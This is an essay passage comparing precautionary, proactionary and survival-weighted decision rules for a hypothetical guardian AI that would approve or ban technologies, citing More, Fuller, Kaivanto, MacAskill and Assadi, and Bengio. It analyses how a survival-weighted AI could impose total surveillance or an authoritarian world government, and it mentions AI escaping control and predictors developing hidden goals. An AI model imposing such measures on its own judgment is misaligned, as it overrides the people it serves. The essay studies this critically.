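Stefánsson says that a risk manager cannot safely apply the precautionary principle unless she can recall all her past decisions and foresee all her future ones. A guardian AI would be better placed to do this than a human planner. It could easily keep a complete record of its past decisions. A chemicals regulator has no authority over foreign laboratories or nuclear weapons, whereas a guardian with a global remit would decide about all of them.

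Predicting which technologies people will propose in 50 years is much harder, because the guardian would have to work out much of the science behind them, and its own approvals would affect what people invented next. Even a complete list might not be enough, because technologies often interact, and 100 of them have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. For example, a machine that makes DNA cheaply is more dangerous if anyone can also get software that designs viruses.

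But the guardian could avoid the cycle without complete foresight by keeping a running total of the risk it had approved since a fixed date and refusing to exceed its limit. With a limit of 0.5 percentage points, it would permit five of the six technologies in the table and block the last. A developer who split the running-case technology into ten parts would get approval for only half of them.

The result would depend on the order in which the technologies arrived, however. If the first five were slightly better phones and the sixth was a cure for cancer, the guardian would have spent its budget on phones. It could save part of the budget for later, but then it would have to forecast what was coming. Alternatively, it could demand a minimum benefit for each unit of risk. That would put a price on risk, and the guardian would then be trading survival against other goods much as it would if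 it maximized expected value. (A later section considers limits and prices written into an AI's objective.)

The guardian would also have to decide whether the budget renews. If it allowed 0.5 percentage points every year, it could approve 50 points of added risk in a century without exceeding its annual limit. If the budget never renewed, the guardian would eventually have to forbid every technology that added any risk, unless other technologies had reduced the total.

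## The proactionary principle

Max More wanted to presume in favor of new technologies rather than give them a risk budget. He led the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. In 2004 the institute held a conference, Vital Progress Summit I, whose keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. They criticized the precautionary principle and concluded that it needed a replacement. *The Proactionary Principle*, which More published as a draft for comment, supplied one based largely on their discussions.

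Steve Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, says More was responding to President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which wanted scientists to lower their ambitions for enhancing people. That helps to explain why More calls the freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He expects anyone who would restrict it to justify doing so.

### The seven clauses

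Version 1.0 has seven clauses. Several of them would fit into any competent cost-benefit analysis.

| Clause | What it requires | Part of ordinary cost-benefit analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof | No |
| 2 | Judge risks by the available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases | Yes |
| 3 | Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones | No |
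| 4 | Treat technological and natural risks alike, and count technology's benefits in full | Yes |
| 5 | Count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, and the risks of its substitutes | Yes |
| 6 | Consider a restriction only if the harm has both significant probability and severity, and keep it proportionate | Partly |
| 7 | When choosing among restrictions, follow an order of priorities | Partly |

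Clause 3 gives hypothetical harms the lowest priority, whereas cost-benefit analysis would weight them by their probability. More defends this by arguing that money and attention spent on speculative dangers cannot go to infections and famines. This is often true, but it depends on the size of the speculative danger.

Clause 6 has the same difficulty. The guardian must first check whether the probability and severity of a harm are both significant. If they are, and the activity also has benefits, the guardian should discount the harm according to how feasible it is for people to adapt. Any restriction that still seems justified must be proportionate to the probable effects. Suppose one technology has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The first has 5,000 expected deaths and the second has eight million. If 0.1% is too small to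 be "significant", the guardian can restrict only the first under clause 6.

Clause 7 ranks human and other intelligent life above other species, harm to health above purely environmental damage, and immediate threats above distant ones. Under the clause, decision makers should then prefer the measure with the highest expected value by giving priority to more certain threats over less certain ones and to irreversible effects over transient ones.

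An analyst who agreed with More about freedom could count it as another benefit. More's burden of proof is harder to include in a cost-benefit analysis, which has no rule that one side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the technology in the running case would raise the worth of the world only from 1 to 1.005. On the guardian's best guesses, the expected value is about 0.975 if it permits the technology and 0.98 if it forbids it, so an analyst would forbid it. But if specialists disputed the added danger and nobody could prove it, More's rule would permit the technology.

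More revised the text in version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which refers to nine component principles but lists ten. He asks for explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate, and requires decision makers to consider doing nothing, listen to everyone affected, keep their methods simple, and set a date to revisit each decision. The opening of version 1.0 set out imperatives for when somebody proposes a restriction, while the new one also gives responsibilities to people who develop and deploy technologies. In an "almost-final" version that November, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More moved the clause on known threats into the order of priorities and added a clause on letting people make their own trade-offs.

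The burden of proof did not change. In a talk, More (2006) describes the principle as not inherently biased against either innovation or caution. This is hard to reconcile with the first clause, which favors innovation in every doubtful case.

### More's case against precaution

More lists six faults in the precautionary principle. He argues that it assumes restrictions do no harm and ignores the benefits of technology, two criticisms that resemble Sunstein's. He also objects that it always assumes the worst case, distracts people from established dangers, and unfairly shifts the burden of proof by casting innovators as reckless.

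More's remaining objection is legal. Under common law, people who injure others are liable in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compares the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an activity before a trial, except that nobody has to persuade a court or take responsibility for harm the injunction causes. This is a good objection to a guardian AI, which could block a cure without being liable to the patients who needed it.

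Most of these criticisms apply only to the strong version of the precautionary principle. More says that all versions are skewed against progress, but Rio's cost-effectiveness clause, which he quotes, allows the costs of a restriction to be considered. He also drops the word "fully" from the Wingspread statement's "not fully established", which makes the signers sound more willing to act without evidence than they were.

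Max More argues that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, there would have been no chlorinated water, no electricity and no X-rays. He may be right about the strong version of the principle. But his list contains only successes, and the same rule might have kept asbestos out of millions of buildings.

### When nobody is left to learn

More wants people to learn by acting as well as by thinking ahead. Fuller's example is the car, which polluted the air until engineers and legislators responded with catalytic converters and tighter laws. Nobody could have worked all of this out in advance, and the mistakes were survivable. If a mistake kills everyone, nobody can learn from it, and having scheduled a review of the decision doesn't help.

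A good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 50 technologies had carried an independent 1% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would still have been about 61%. Survivors would see 50 successes and might conclude that they were good at managing risk.

The priorities in clause 7 also conflict with one another. Suppose a guardian can stop only one of two threats. An outbreak of disease is certain to kill 10,000 people this year, and a hypothetical engineered virus has a 1% chance of killing everyone 30 years from now. The virus's effects would be irreversible, and it accounts for 80 million expected deaths. More's preference for the highest expected value favors stopping the virus, but his preferences for immediate and known threats favor stopping the outbreak. He does not say which preference should take priority.

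In the running case, extinction is severe, but the technology adds only one percentage point to its probability. If that increase is not "significant", the guardian is not allowed to consider a ban, so it permits the technology. If it is significant, the guardian can consider a ban and cannot discount the harm, since nobody can adapt to extinction. The ban must still be proportionate. It is not proportionate by plain expected value, though someone who put more weight on survival might disagree. The preference for preventing irreversible harm has no effect here, because clause 7 ranks restrictions against each other and the guardian has only one available.

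More gives no number for "significant", and Holbrook and Briggle point out in *Knowledge kills action* that the word leaves plenty of room for restrictions. They argue that the two principles differ in degree, not kind, because More does not recommend acting in total ignorance and nobody seriously proposes stopping all industry. Either principle can also serve opposite interests. For an environmentalist, the worst outcome of hydraulic fracturing for gas is pollution, and for an investor it is a poor return, so both could call themselves precautionary. Holbrook and Briggle would rather have supporters and opponents discuss each case together, including who should pay for studies and who should be held accountable for any harm.

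A guardian AI could hold such discussions, but it would still need a rule for cases where the two sides could not agree. In those cases, the burden of proof matters more than Holbrook and Briggle acknowledge. Anyone seeking a ban under More's rule would have to prove a one-percentage-point change in the chance of an event that has never happened, which may be impossible however dangerous the technology is. The proactionary principle therefore makes technologies hardest to restrict when they risk extinction, the harm for which trial and error is most dangerous.

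In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) makes a related objection to an essay in which More applied his ideas to AI. Wood accepts that regulators should often let people make local mistakes and learn from them. But he thinks that when the risk is global "ruin", people should carefully study how AI could fail before anyone goes ahead. He compares advanced AI to a fertile valley on the far side of a dangerous river. Travelers can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a good place to build a bridge.

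Wood and More also disagreed about how to estimate the danger. More had quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If all eight are necessary and each has an independent 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 0.4%. Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways, including through hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between systems, so More should add the probabilities rather than multiply them. Four unrelated routes with a 1% chance each would make the probability about 4%. (These percentages are illustrative.) More conceded that adding makes sense for the full range of dangers, but still considered multiplying mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom.

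In the same reply, More denied that he wanted AI without safety measures. He would hold developers and users accountable through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance rather than through a central department of AI. He fears that companies would end up controlling the department meant to regulate them, and he cites American nuclear regulation as an example of central regulation that went badly.

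These concerns about regulators are serious, but liability provides redress only after the harm, so it cannot work for extinction. It is also a weak deterrent to smaller catastrophes. Neither a company nor its insurer can lose more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger catastrophe costs them nothing extra.

### Fuller and Lipińska's proactionary state

Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska's *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) turns More's principle into a moral duty and a program for the welfare state. They want governments to organize risk-taking, whereas More mostly wants governments to interfere less.

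Fuller thinks the welfare state took a wrong turn with John Rawls, who justified it by people's wish that their own fate not be too bad. In a proactionary welfare state, the government would encourage people to take risks comparable to those their ancestors took, keep better track of the results, and compensate anyone harmed. Fuller would measure progress by how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater risks.

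In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller explains how the two principles could work together. The proactionary principle would govern innovation in general, and precaution would be a side constraint, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to invoke precaution. He says this is roughly the opposite of the arrangement in European Union law. He also argues that laboratory experiments and simulations cannot replace trying a technology out in the real world, especially when it combines sciences that researchers usually study separately.

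Many critics ask who would bear the risks. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, a largely favorable review, reports an objection by the bioethicist Carl Elliott, who thinks Fuller and Lipińska show little awareness of how their book's plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities. Elliott brings up the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Fuller and Lipińska say of one of their proposals, "Yes, this is eugenics", though they distinguish it from the authoritarian kind. David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, add that people have very unequal access to the information they need to take risks sensibly, but they credit the book with bringing equity into a movement that mostly trusts markets.

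Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar question whether there is a moral duty to innovate. They argue that humans do innovate, but that doesn't mean they ought to. They agree with the proactionaries that good decisions do not always put safety before gains, since heroes sometimes have excellent reasons to put gains first. They accept that someone may choose to play Russian roulette, but they think precaution becomes mandatory when the danger falls on people who have not consented to it.

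A technology that might cause extinction puts everyone at risk, and hardly anyone will have consented. Bans raise a consent problem too, because patients who die for lack of a banned cure did not agree to the ban.

Compensation is supposed to make the risks Fuller would allow acceptable, but after extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. In *Blank and Pitiless* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020), a review of a later book by Fuller, Robert Frodeman argues that Fuller ignores scale. Since the atomic bomb, technology has been able to destroy humanity, and no later benefit could make up for that. Frodeman also doubts that the workers who suffered in the factories of the Industrial Revolution would have agreed to suffer for later generations.

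Writing for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, Fuller responds to concerns about extinction by claiming that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, but are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. In an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he adds that losing a large part of humanity is much more likely than losing all of it. He criticizes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for work on existential risk, for treating risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

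If Fuller is right, the figures in the running case are wrong, because the chance of survival is close to 100% under both options, and the guardian should permit the technology. He therefore disagrees with people who fear extinction mostly about the facts. He describes humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". A gambler like that never bets everything, so if extinction is possible after all, Fuller's comparison is a reason to make an exception for risks of extinction.

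### The innovation principle and Kaivanto's compromise

Since 2013, European industry has promoted a milder "innovation principle", proposed by an association of companies now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum. Under this principle, European Union institutions should fully assess and address how new policies affect innovation. Some critics see it as a way for lobbyists to neutralize the precautionary principle. The European Commission has adopted a version of the innovation principle that mainly asks officials to make legislation friendly to innovation.

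Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Both concern the losses from blocking a safe technology or allowing a harmful one, and a sensible regulator considers both kinds of loss. The strong forms conflict because each gives absolute priority to avoiding one kind. This violates the continuity axiom, which is related to the Archimedean condition in Peterson's proofs.

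Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which studies how to separate a signal from noise. The regulator sees some evidence, such as test results, that looks more alarming on average for harmful technologies than for safe ones. But the two groups overlap, so the regulator needs a threshold. The best threshold is the point where the evidence is *L* times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a safe one, where

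*L* = (chance an action is safe ÷ chance it is harmful) × (loss from blocking a safe action ÷ loss from allowing a harmful one).

If *L* is extremely low, almost any evidence would justify a ban, so the regulator should not wait for more, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. If *L* is extremely high, almost no evidence would be strong enough to justify a ban, so the regulator should give a green light at once, as the weak innovation principle recommends. In between, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, where the regulator waits and monitors. How extreme *L* must be for the regulator to act without waiting depends on how well current science can tell harmful technologies from safe ones.

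In the running case, the technology has about a 1% chance of being certain to kill everyone and is otherwise harmless. Blocking a harmless technology lowers the expected value from 1.96 to 0.98, and allowing a lethal one lowers it from 0.98 to zero. Each mistake loses 0.98, so the losses cancel in the formula, leaving only the odds, which are about 97 to 1 in favor of safety. The guardian should therefore forbid the technology only if it finds evidence at least 97 times as likely to come from a lethal technology as from a harmless one. Evidence at that threshold would raise the chance that the technology is lethal to half and cut the chance of survival to 49%, the breakeven point from the first section. If science could not distinguish lethal technologies from harmless ones at all, the guardian should permit the technology immediately.

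As a practical measure, Kaivanto suggests regulatory sandboxes, trials in which companies test a product for a limited time, on a limited scale and under a regulator's supervision. By one count, 142 sandboxes were operating worldwide in 2024, many of them for financial technology. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes can work for particular applications of general-purpose AI models but not for the models themselves. A sandbox also protects the public only if failures stay inside it, and nobody could promise that for a self-spreading virus or an AI capable of escaping human control.

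The weak principles in Kaivanto's compromise do not assign the burden of proof, which is the main difference between More's proactionary principle and the strong precautionary principle. Without that assignment, they amount to cost-benefit analysis with careful attention to both kinds of error. This is a reasonable decision rule for a guardian AI, but it is not distinctively precautionary or proactionary.

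### Proactionary arguments about AI

In American debates, the proactionary default is usually called "permissionless innovation". The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that precaution leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), he concedes that precaution is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. His essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) presents a choice for AI between the red light of the precautionary principle and the green light of the proactionary principle, with many hybrids in between.

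In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, drew on Thierer's work to argue that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto calls the foundation's position a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution, which demands scientific evidence that damage will not occur. The comparison is a little unfair to Thierer, who would set aside his default given a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm. A compelling case requires less than certainty, though it is unclear what would count as one for a system that nobody has built yet.

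In January 2026, More debated the future of AI online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and two other longtime transhumanists. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, More emphasized the risk of not using advanced AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of aging and that AI could help. The argument fits his principle well, since aging is about as known and proven as a threat can be. But aging is not an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, because new generations replace the people who die.

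Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that refused to comply. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, along with defenses such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Layers make sense for failures that people can survive and repair, while Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety makes sense if the first serious failure would wipe out humanity.

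The argument from aging is strongest when only living people count. If the technology in the running case ended aging and saved 40 million lives a year, a two-year ban would result in 80 million deaths, as many as the expected deaths from the extra percentage point of extinction risk. These numbers are illustrative, and Bostrom examines the question in more detail in his 2026 case for early superintelligence, discussed later. Someone who also cares about the billions of people not yet born will find the comparison much less persuasive.

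*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* addresses that second group, the people who care most about the distant future. It argues that a global pause on AI is also risky, because it makes long-term stagnation more likely and a future without advanced AI is not very safe. This argument doesn't depend on giving freedom special value or on assigning a burden of proof. In the running case, if stagnation lowered the chance of survival under a ban from 98% to 96%, below the 97% chance with the technology, even a guardian that cared only about survival would permit the technology.

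## How extra weight on survival changes what an AI permits

A guardian AI that cared only about survival would permit any technology whose absence made extinction more likely. Putting more weight on survival therefore differs from being cautious about new technology, although the two often lead to the same decision. A short formula shows when they do. The formula and the figures calculated from it are illustrative and come from no published source.

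### The threshold formula

Let s₀ be humanity's chance of survival if the AI forbids a technology and s₁ the chance if the AI permits it. Let v₀ and v₁ be the worth of the surviving world in each case. An AI with a survival-weighted objective adds a bonus W to the worth of any world in which humanity survives, and extinction is still worth 0. Forbidding then has an expected value of s₀(W + v₀), and permitting has an expected value of s₁(W + v₁). The AI permits the technology if

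s₁(W + v₁) > s₀(W + v₀).

Dividing both sides by s₀(W + v₁) and subtracting each from 1 gives

1 − s₁/s₀ < (v₁ − v₀)/(W + v₁).

The left side is the fraction of humanity's survival chance that the technology takes away. The right side is the fraction of the value of surviving with the technology, including the survival bonus, that the technology itself adds. A larger bonus shrinks the right side, so the AI tolerates less risk.

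In the running example, v₀ is 1 and v₁ is 2, so the right side is 1/(W + 2). The technology lowers the chance of survival from 98% to 97%, a proportional loss of about 1.02%.

| Bonus W | Largest loss of survival chance tolerated | Lowest acceptable chance, starting from 98% | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | Permit |
| 8 | 10% | 88.2% | Permit |
| 48 | 2% | 96.04% | Permit |
| 96 | 1.02% | 97% | Tie |
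| 98 | 1% | 97.02% | Forbid |
| 998 | 0.1% | 97.9% | Forbid |

The decision flips at W = 96, where both options have an expected value of 95.06. At that point, survival itself counts 96 times as much as everything else of value in the world without the technology. This threshold is equivalent to the multiplier of 49 in earlier sections, because extinction without a bonus destroys a world worth 2, and multiplying that loss by 49 gives 98, which is what the same world is worth with a bonus of 96.

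The formula depends on the proportional loss in the chance of survival, so an AI is stricter about each percentage point when humanity is already in danger. With W = 20, it tolerates a proportional loss of up to about 4.5%, so for the same benefits it would let a technology lower the chance of survival from 98% to 97%, but not from 10% to 9%.

A fixed bonus also matters less as the world improves. Suppose the world is now worth 100 to an AI with W = 98, and a new technology would double that to 200. The AI would accept losing up to 100/298, or about 34%, of humanity's chance of survival to get the technology. When the world was worth 1, it would accept losing only 1% for a doubling. To keep the AI equally cautious, a designer would have to make the bonus grow with the worth of the world, but testing the AI on today's decisions would not reveal this need.

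### Where a large bonus differs from strong precaution

When a technology makes survival less likely, an AI with a very large W behaves much like one that follows the strong precautionary principle. But as long as W is finite, a large enough benefit will lead the AI to accept the risk. If the world with the technology were worth 200, for example, a survival-weighted AI would permit it unless W exceeded about 19,300, whereas the strong principle would still forbid it.

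The two diverge completely when a technology makes survival more likely. If it also improves the world, the AI permits it whatever the survival bonus W. If it makes the world worse, the AI still permits it when the proportional gain in survival chance is greater than (v₀ − v₁)/(W + v₁), and a large enough W makes that threshold arbitrarily small.

Suppose a system of total surveillance would halve the worth of the world, from 1 to 0.5, and raise the chance of survival from 98% to 98.1%. An AI with W above about 490 would choose the surveillance. With W at a million, it would do so for a proportional gain of one part in two million. And since it maximizes expected value, it would regard the surveillance as compulsory. A guardian with only the power to stop things could still impose it, for instance by stopping anyone who traveled without a tracking device. (Objectives based on human power,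 which come up later, would count the loss of freedom differently.)

Strong precaution would treat the surveillance like any other activity that might cause harm, and would require the people proposing it to show that it was safe. The survival-weighted AI does not require this proof, because its formula has no default. Swapping the labels "forbid" and "permit" would not change the result, as long as each option kept its own probabilities and values.

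For the same reason, neither side bears the burden of proof. Suppose half the specialists think a technology would lower the chance of survival from 98% to 97%, the other half think it would raise it to 99%, and the AI finds both groups equally credible. It then estimates a 98% chance of survival with or without the technology, so it permits the technology for its benefits, however large W is. This dispute alone would justify a ban under the strong precautionary principle and rule out a ban under Max More's proactionary principle.

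An AI of this kind avoids the circular preferences described earlier because it ranks every option on a single scale. It gives up the idea that a big enough difference in risk always determines the choice.

### Absolute priority for survival

If W grows without limit, the AI eventually chooses whichever option gives the best chance of survival and considers other benefits only to break ties. Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule is close to this. Under that rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include more than extinction, so a guardian following maxipok would also try to prevent a permanent global tyranny, for example. In the running case, where extinction is the only catastrophe, maxipok forbids the technology.

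In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against maxipok from a position its supporters mostly share. They assume that the most important thing about today's biggest decisions is how they affect the distant future, but deny that preventing existential catastrophe is the only good way to affect it. Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. Maxipok recommends the world government, although the world is better in expectation without it.

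To separate the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action with a baseline. Let P₀ and P₁ be the chances of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline and under the action, and K₀ and K₁ the expected value of the future in each case if humanity avoids one. The action changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Only existential impact counts under Maxipok. If the future without the world government is worth 1, the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a total of −0.04. In the running case, with the ban as the baseline, permission has an existential impact of −0.01 and a trajectory impact of +0.97.

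A moderate survival bonus is enough to produce the same mistake. By the threshold formula, an AI would set up the world government at any W above 4, far below the 96 needed to forbid the technology in the running case. An AI with W = 50 would therefore permit a technology that added a percentage point of extinction risk, but impose an authoritarian government to remove the same amount of risk. These choices are consistent, because the technology doubles the world's value and the government reduces that value by only a twentieth.

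#### Is the future all or nothing?

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, because a permanent loss of 5% would then hardly ever be at stake. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several arguments for it.

Surviving and being reasonably decent may not be enough for a civilization to drift toward the best kind of society. An immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

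Another argument for maxipok is that value has an upper limit, and that most surviving civilizations would come close to it. But it is hard to believe that badness has a limit too, since a hellish future with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Without such a limit, some futures could be vastly worse than others. If the worst were bad enough, even a tiny chance of one would make humanity's survival undesirable in expectation, the opposite of what a supporter of maxipok wants to show.

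Or perhaps the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future either achieves it or is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that different groups may control different parts of space, and if only some use their resources in the best way, the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. They add that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should usually expect a spread of outcomes, because averaging an all-or-nothing distribution with a smoother one gives some probability to outcomes in the middle.

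The argument about divided resources seems the most damaging to Dichotomy, because it holds even if one accepts the claim about the best use of resources. It also implies that people can influence how much each group controls, as well as survival.

#### Replies to the argument

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it makes no sense to call it false. He would judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically follow. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi chose an unusually strong version of maxipok, which needs an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. He also wants practical guidance on finding better actions, because even if such actions exist, people who look for them may not do better than people who follow maxipok.

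This reply is a good defense of maxipok as advice to people, because someone who uses a rule of thumb can drop it when it recommends an authoritarian world government. But an AI with maxipok as its objective would have no reason to drop it, and would look for cases where a large sacrifice brings a small gain in safety. So the reply is a weak defense of maxipok for a guardian AI, unless the guardian has another objective for deciding when to make exceptions.

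Cotton-Barratt has more sympathy for a weaker form of Dichotomy. It holds that most things that could become locked in and predictably move civilization away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so maxipok would count them. They would include many tyrannies, but not MacAskill and Assadi's world government, which preserves 95% of the value.

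A guardian would also need an exact boundary between a drastic loss and a tolerable one. If it defined a drastic loss as 90% or more of the future's value, it would accept a certain and permanent loss of 89% in return for any reduction, however small, in the chance of a drastic one.

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade, often within years, whereas extinction clearly lasts. If she is right, trajectory impact would be small in practice. She grants that advanced AI might change this, for example by making a dictator immortal, and is inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than she used to.

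MacAskill replied under her post that he saw a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilization above 50%, though he accepted that the figure for predictable effects is lower. His first estimate is so low partly because he counts a civilization run by AI as a continuation of Earth-originating life, which many people would not. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, pointed out that preventing extinction this century matters so much only if the risk later becomes permanently low. The usual reason for expecting this is that humanity will spread through space, which might also preserve its ideas and social structures.

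Hutchinson's doubt is weakest for a guardian AI. MacAskill and Assadi think AI enforcement is one of the most likely ways for institutions to become permanent, since an AI could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals had not changed. A guardian would be this kind of system, so any mistake in how it valued the surviving world could be as permanent as extinction.

A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, raises the more practical objection that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. People disagree about whether to slow AI down or to press on and solve the safety problem before someone reckless builds a dangerous system. An AI that gives survival absolute priority would choose whichever option it estimated to be even slightly better for survival, although each estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

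### Choosing by the worst estimate

A guardian with unreliable estimates can work with a set of them and judge each option by its worst estimate. To illustrate with different figures from those in the running case, suppose the guardian thinks that permitting a technology gives humanity a 92% to 99.9% chance of survival, while forbidding it gives a 95% to 96% chance.

| Option | Worst estimate | Midpoint | Best estimate |
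|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | 95% | 95.5% | 96% |
| Permit | 92% | 95.95% | 99.9% |

A guardian that cares only about survival permits the technology if it uses the midpoints and forbids it if it uses the worst estimates. Under maximin, the options would be equal, because extinction is possible under both.

The size of the survival bonus and the treatment of uncertainty are separate choices. If the guardian uses the midpoints, it permits the technology at any W, because permission gives both a better chance of survival and a better world. If it uses the worst estimates, with the worlds still worth 1 and 2, it forbids the technology only when W is above about 30. So a designer who wanted a cautious AI but relied only on an enormous bonus would get one that permitted this technology.

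Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized learning agent that considers a set of models of the world and follows the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favorable model. A single number sets how many models are in the set, and a larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. They prove that, under an assumption about the models available to it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never cause an "unprecedented event", even if its designers cannot say exactly which events they fear.

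Extinction and the end of aging would both be unprecedented. An agent that compares options by their worst estimates is also reluctant to explore, so it may defer to a mentor, who could be a human. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls toward zero. The mentor is important for a guardian because comparing worst estimates favors the better-understood option, which may not be the status quo. For example, the chance of survival might be between 90% and 99.5% under a ban, perhaps because nobody knew how badly humanity needed the technology against natural pandemics, and between 94% and 95% if the technology were permitted. The guardian would permit it because 94% is higher than 90%, even though the midpoints slightly favor the ban.

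The result also depends on how wide the set of estimates is. In the table's example, the guardian would still forbid the technology if every range were a fifth as wide around the same midpoint, but not if every range were a tenth as wide. So someone has to decide which estimates are plausible enough to count, and one alarming estimate can determine the outcome.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to limit the influence of far-fetched estimates. They assume that one of a set of competing theories of the world is correct. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide a real danger if most of the other theories missed it. Using only the most alarming prediction would be safe, but would let a single far-fetched theory block an action. Their method weights each theory by how well it fits the evidence, finds the theory for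 which this weight multiplied by the predicted probability of harm is highest, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate of the danger.

Here is an illustrative committee of three.

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 89.9% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Worried | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

The members' predictions of harm average about 6%, and the highest is 100%. The method selects the theory that predicts danger, so the AI treats the probability of harm as 50%.

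Bengio and colleagues prove that, in the simplest setting, an estimate chosen this way will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires that the true theory be among those the AI considers from the start, and that the AI have seen enough independent observations of the same process. A guardian deciding about a new kind of technology would have few relevant observations, and it could not learn the risk of extinction from repeated cases.

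### A fixed limit on risk

The AI in the committee proposal rejects any action whose estimated danger is above a limit. A simple limit can leave a guardian with no options. In the running case, the chance of extinction is 2% with a ban and 3% without one. If the limit is 2.5%, the guardian bans the technology. If it is 1%, neither option is acceptable. If it is 5%, both are, and the guardian needs another rule to choose between them.

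*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) measures risk against a default so that at least one option is always permitted. Its "Scientist AI" predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. A guardrail checks each proposed action, including answering a question, by comparing the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If the difference on a logarithmic scale exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds its answer and can switch to a safe fallback. Abstaining always passes this check because it is the default, so it adds no risk.

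If a ban counts as abstaining in the running case, the odds of extinction are 2 to 98 with the ban and 3 to 97 with permission, an increase of about 52%. The guardrail would forbid the technology if its limit were any lower than this increase. Benefits do not enter the calculation, so the decision would be the same for a world worth 200 as for a world worth 2.

Measuring risk by odds makes the limit strict about small dangers. A technology that raised the chance of extinction from one in a million to two in a million would double the odds, so a guardrail that only just allowed the technology in the running case would block this one. The added risk would barely affect the decision of an AI with W = 98. A limit on added probability would instead be lenient about small dangers. Both kinds of limit still have the earlier problem that each part can pass while the whole fails.

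Bengio and colleagues designed the guardrail for an AI's own outputs, not for ruling on humanity's technologies. Their safety argument covers the danger that the predictor might develop hidden goals, but not mistakes caused by too little data, which would be one of the main worries about a guardian.

### Which principle each design resembles

None of these designs exactly reproduces a principle from the earlier sections, but each has a near relative.

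| Design | Running case | Default | Closest principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | Permits below W = 96, forbids above it | None | Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle |
| Absolute priority for survival | Forbids | None | Steel and Bartha's lexical version |
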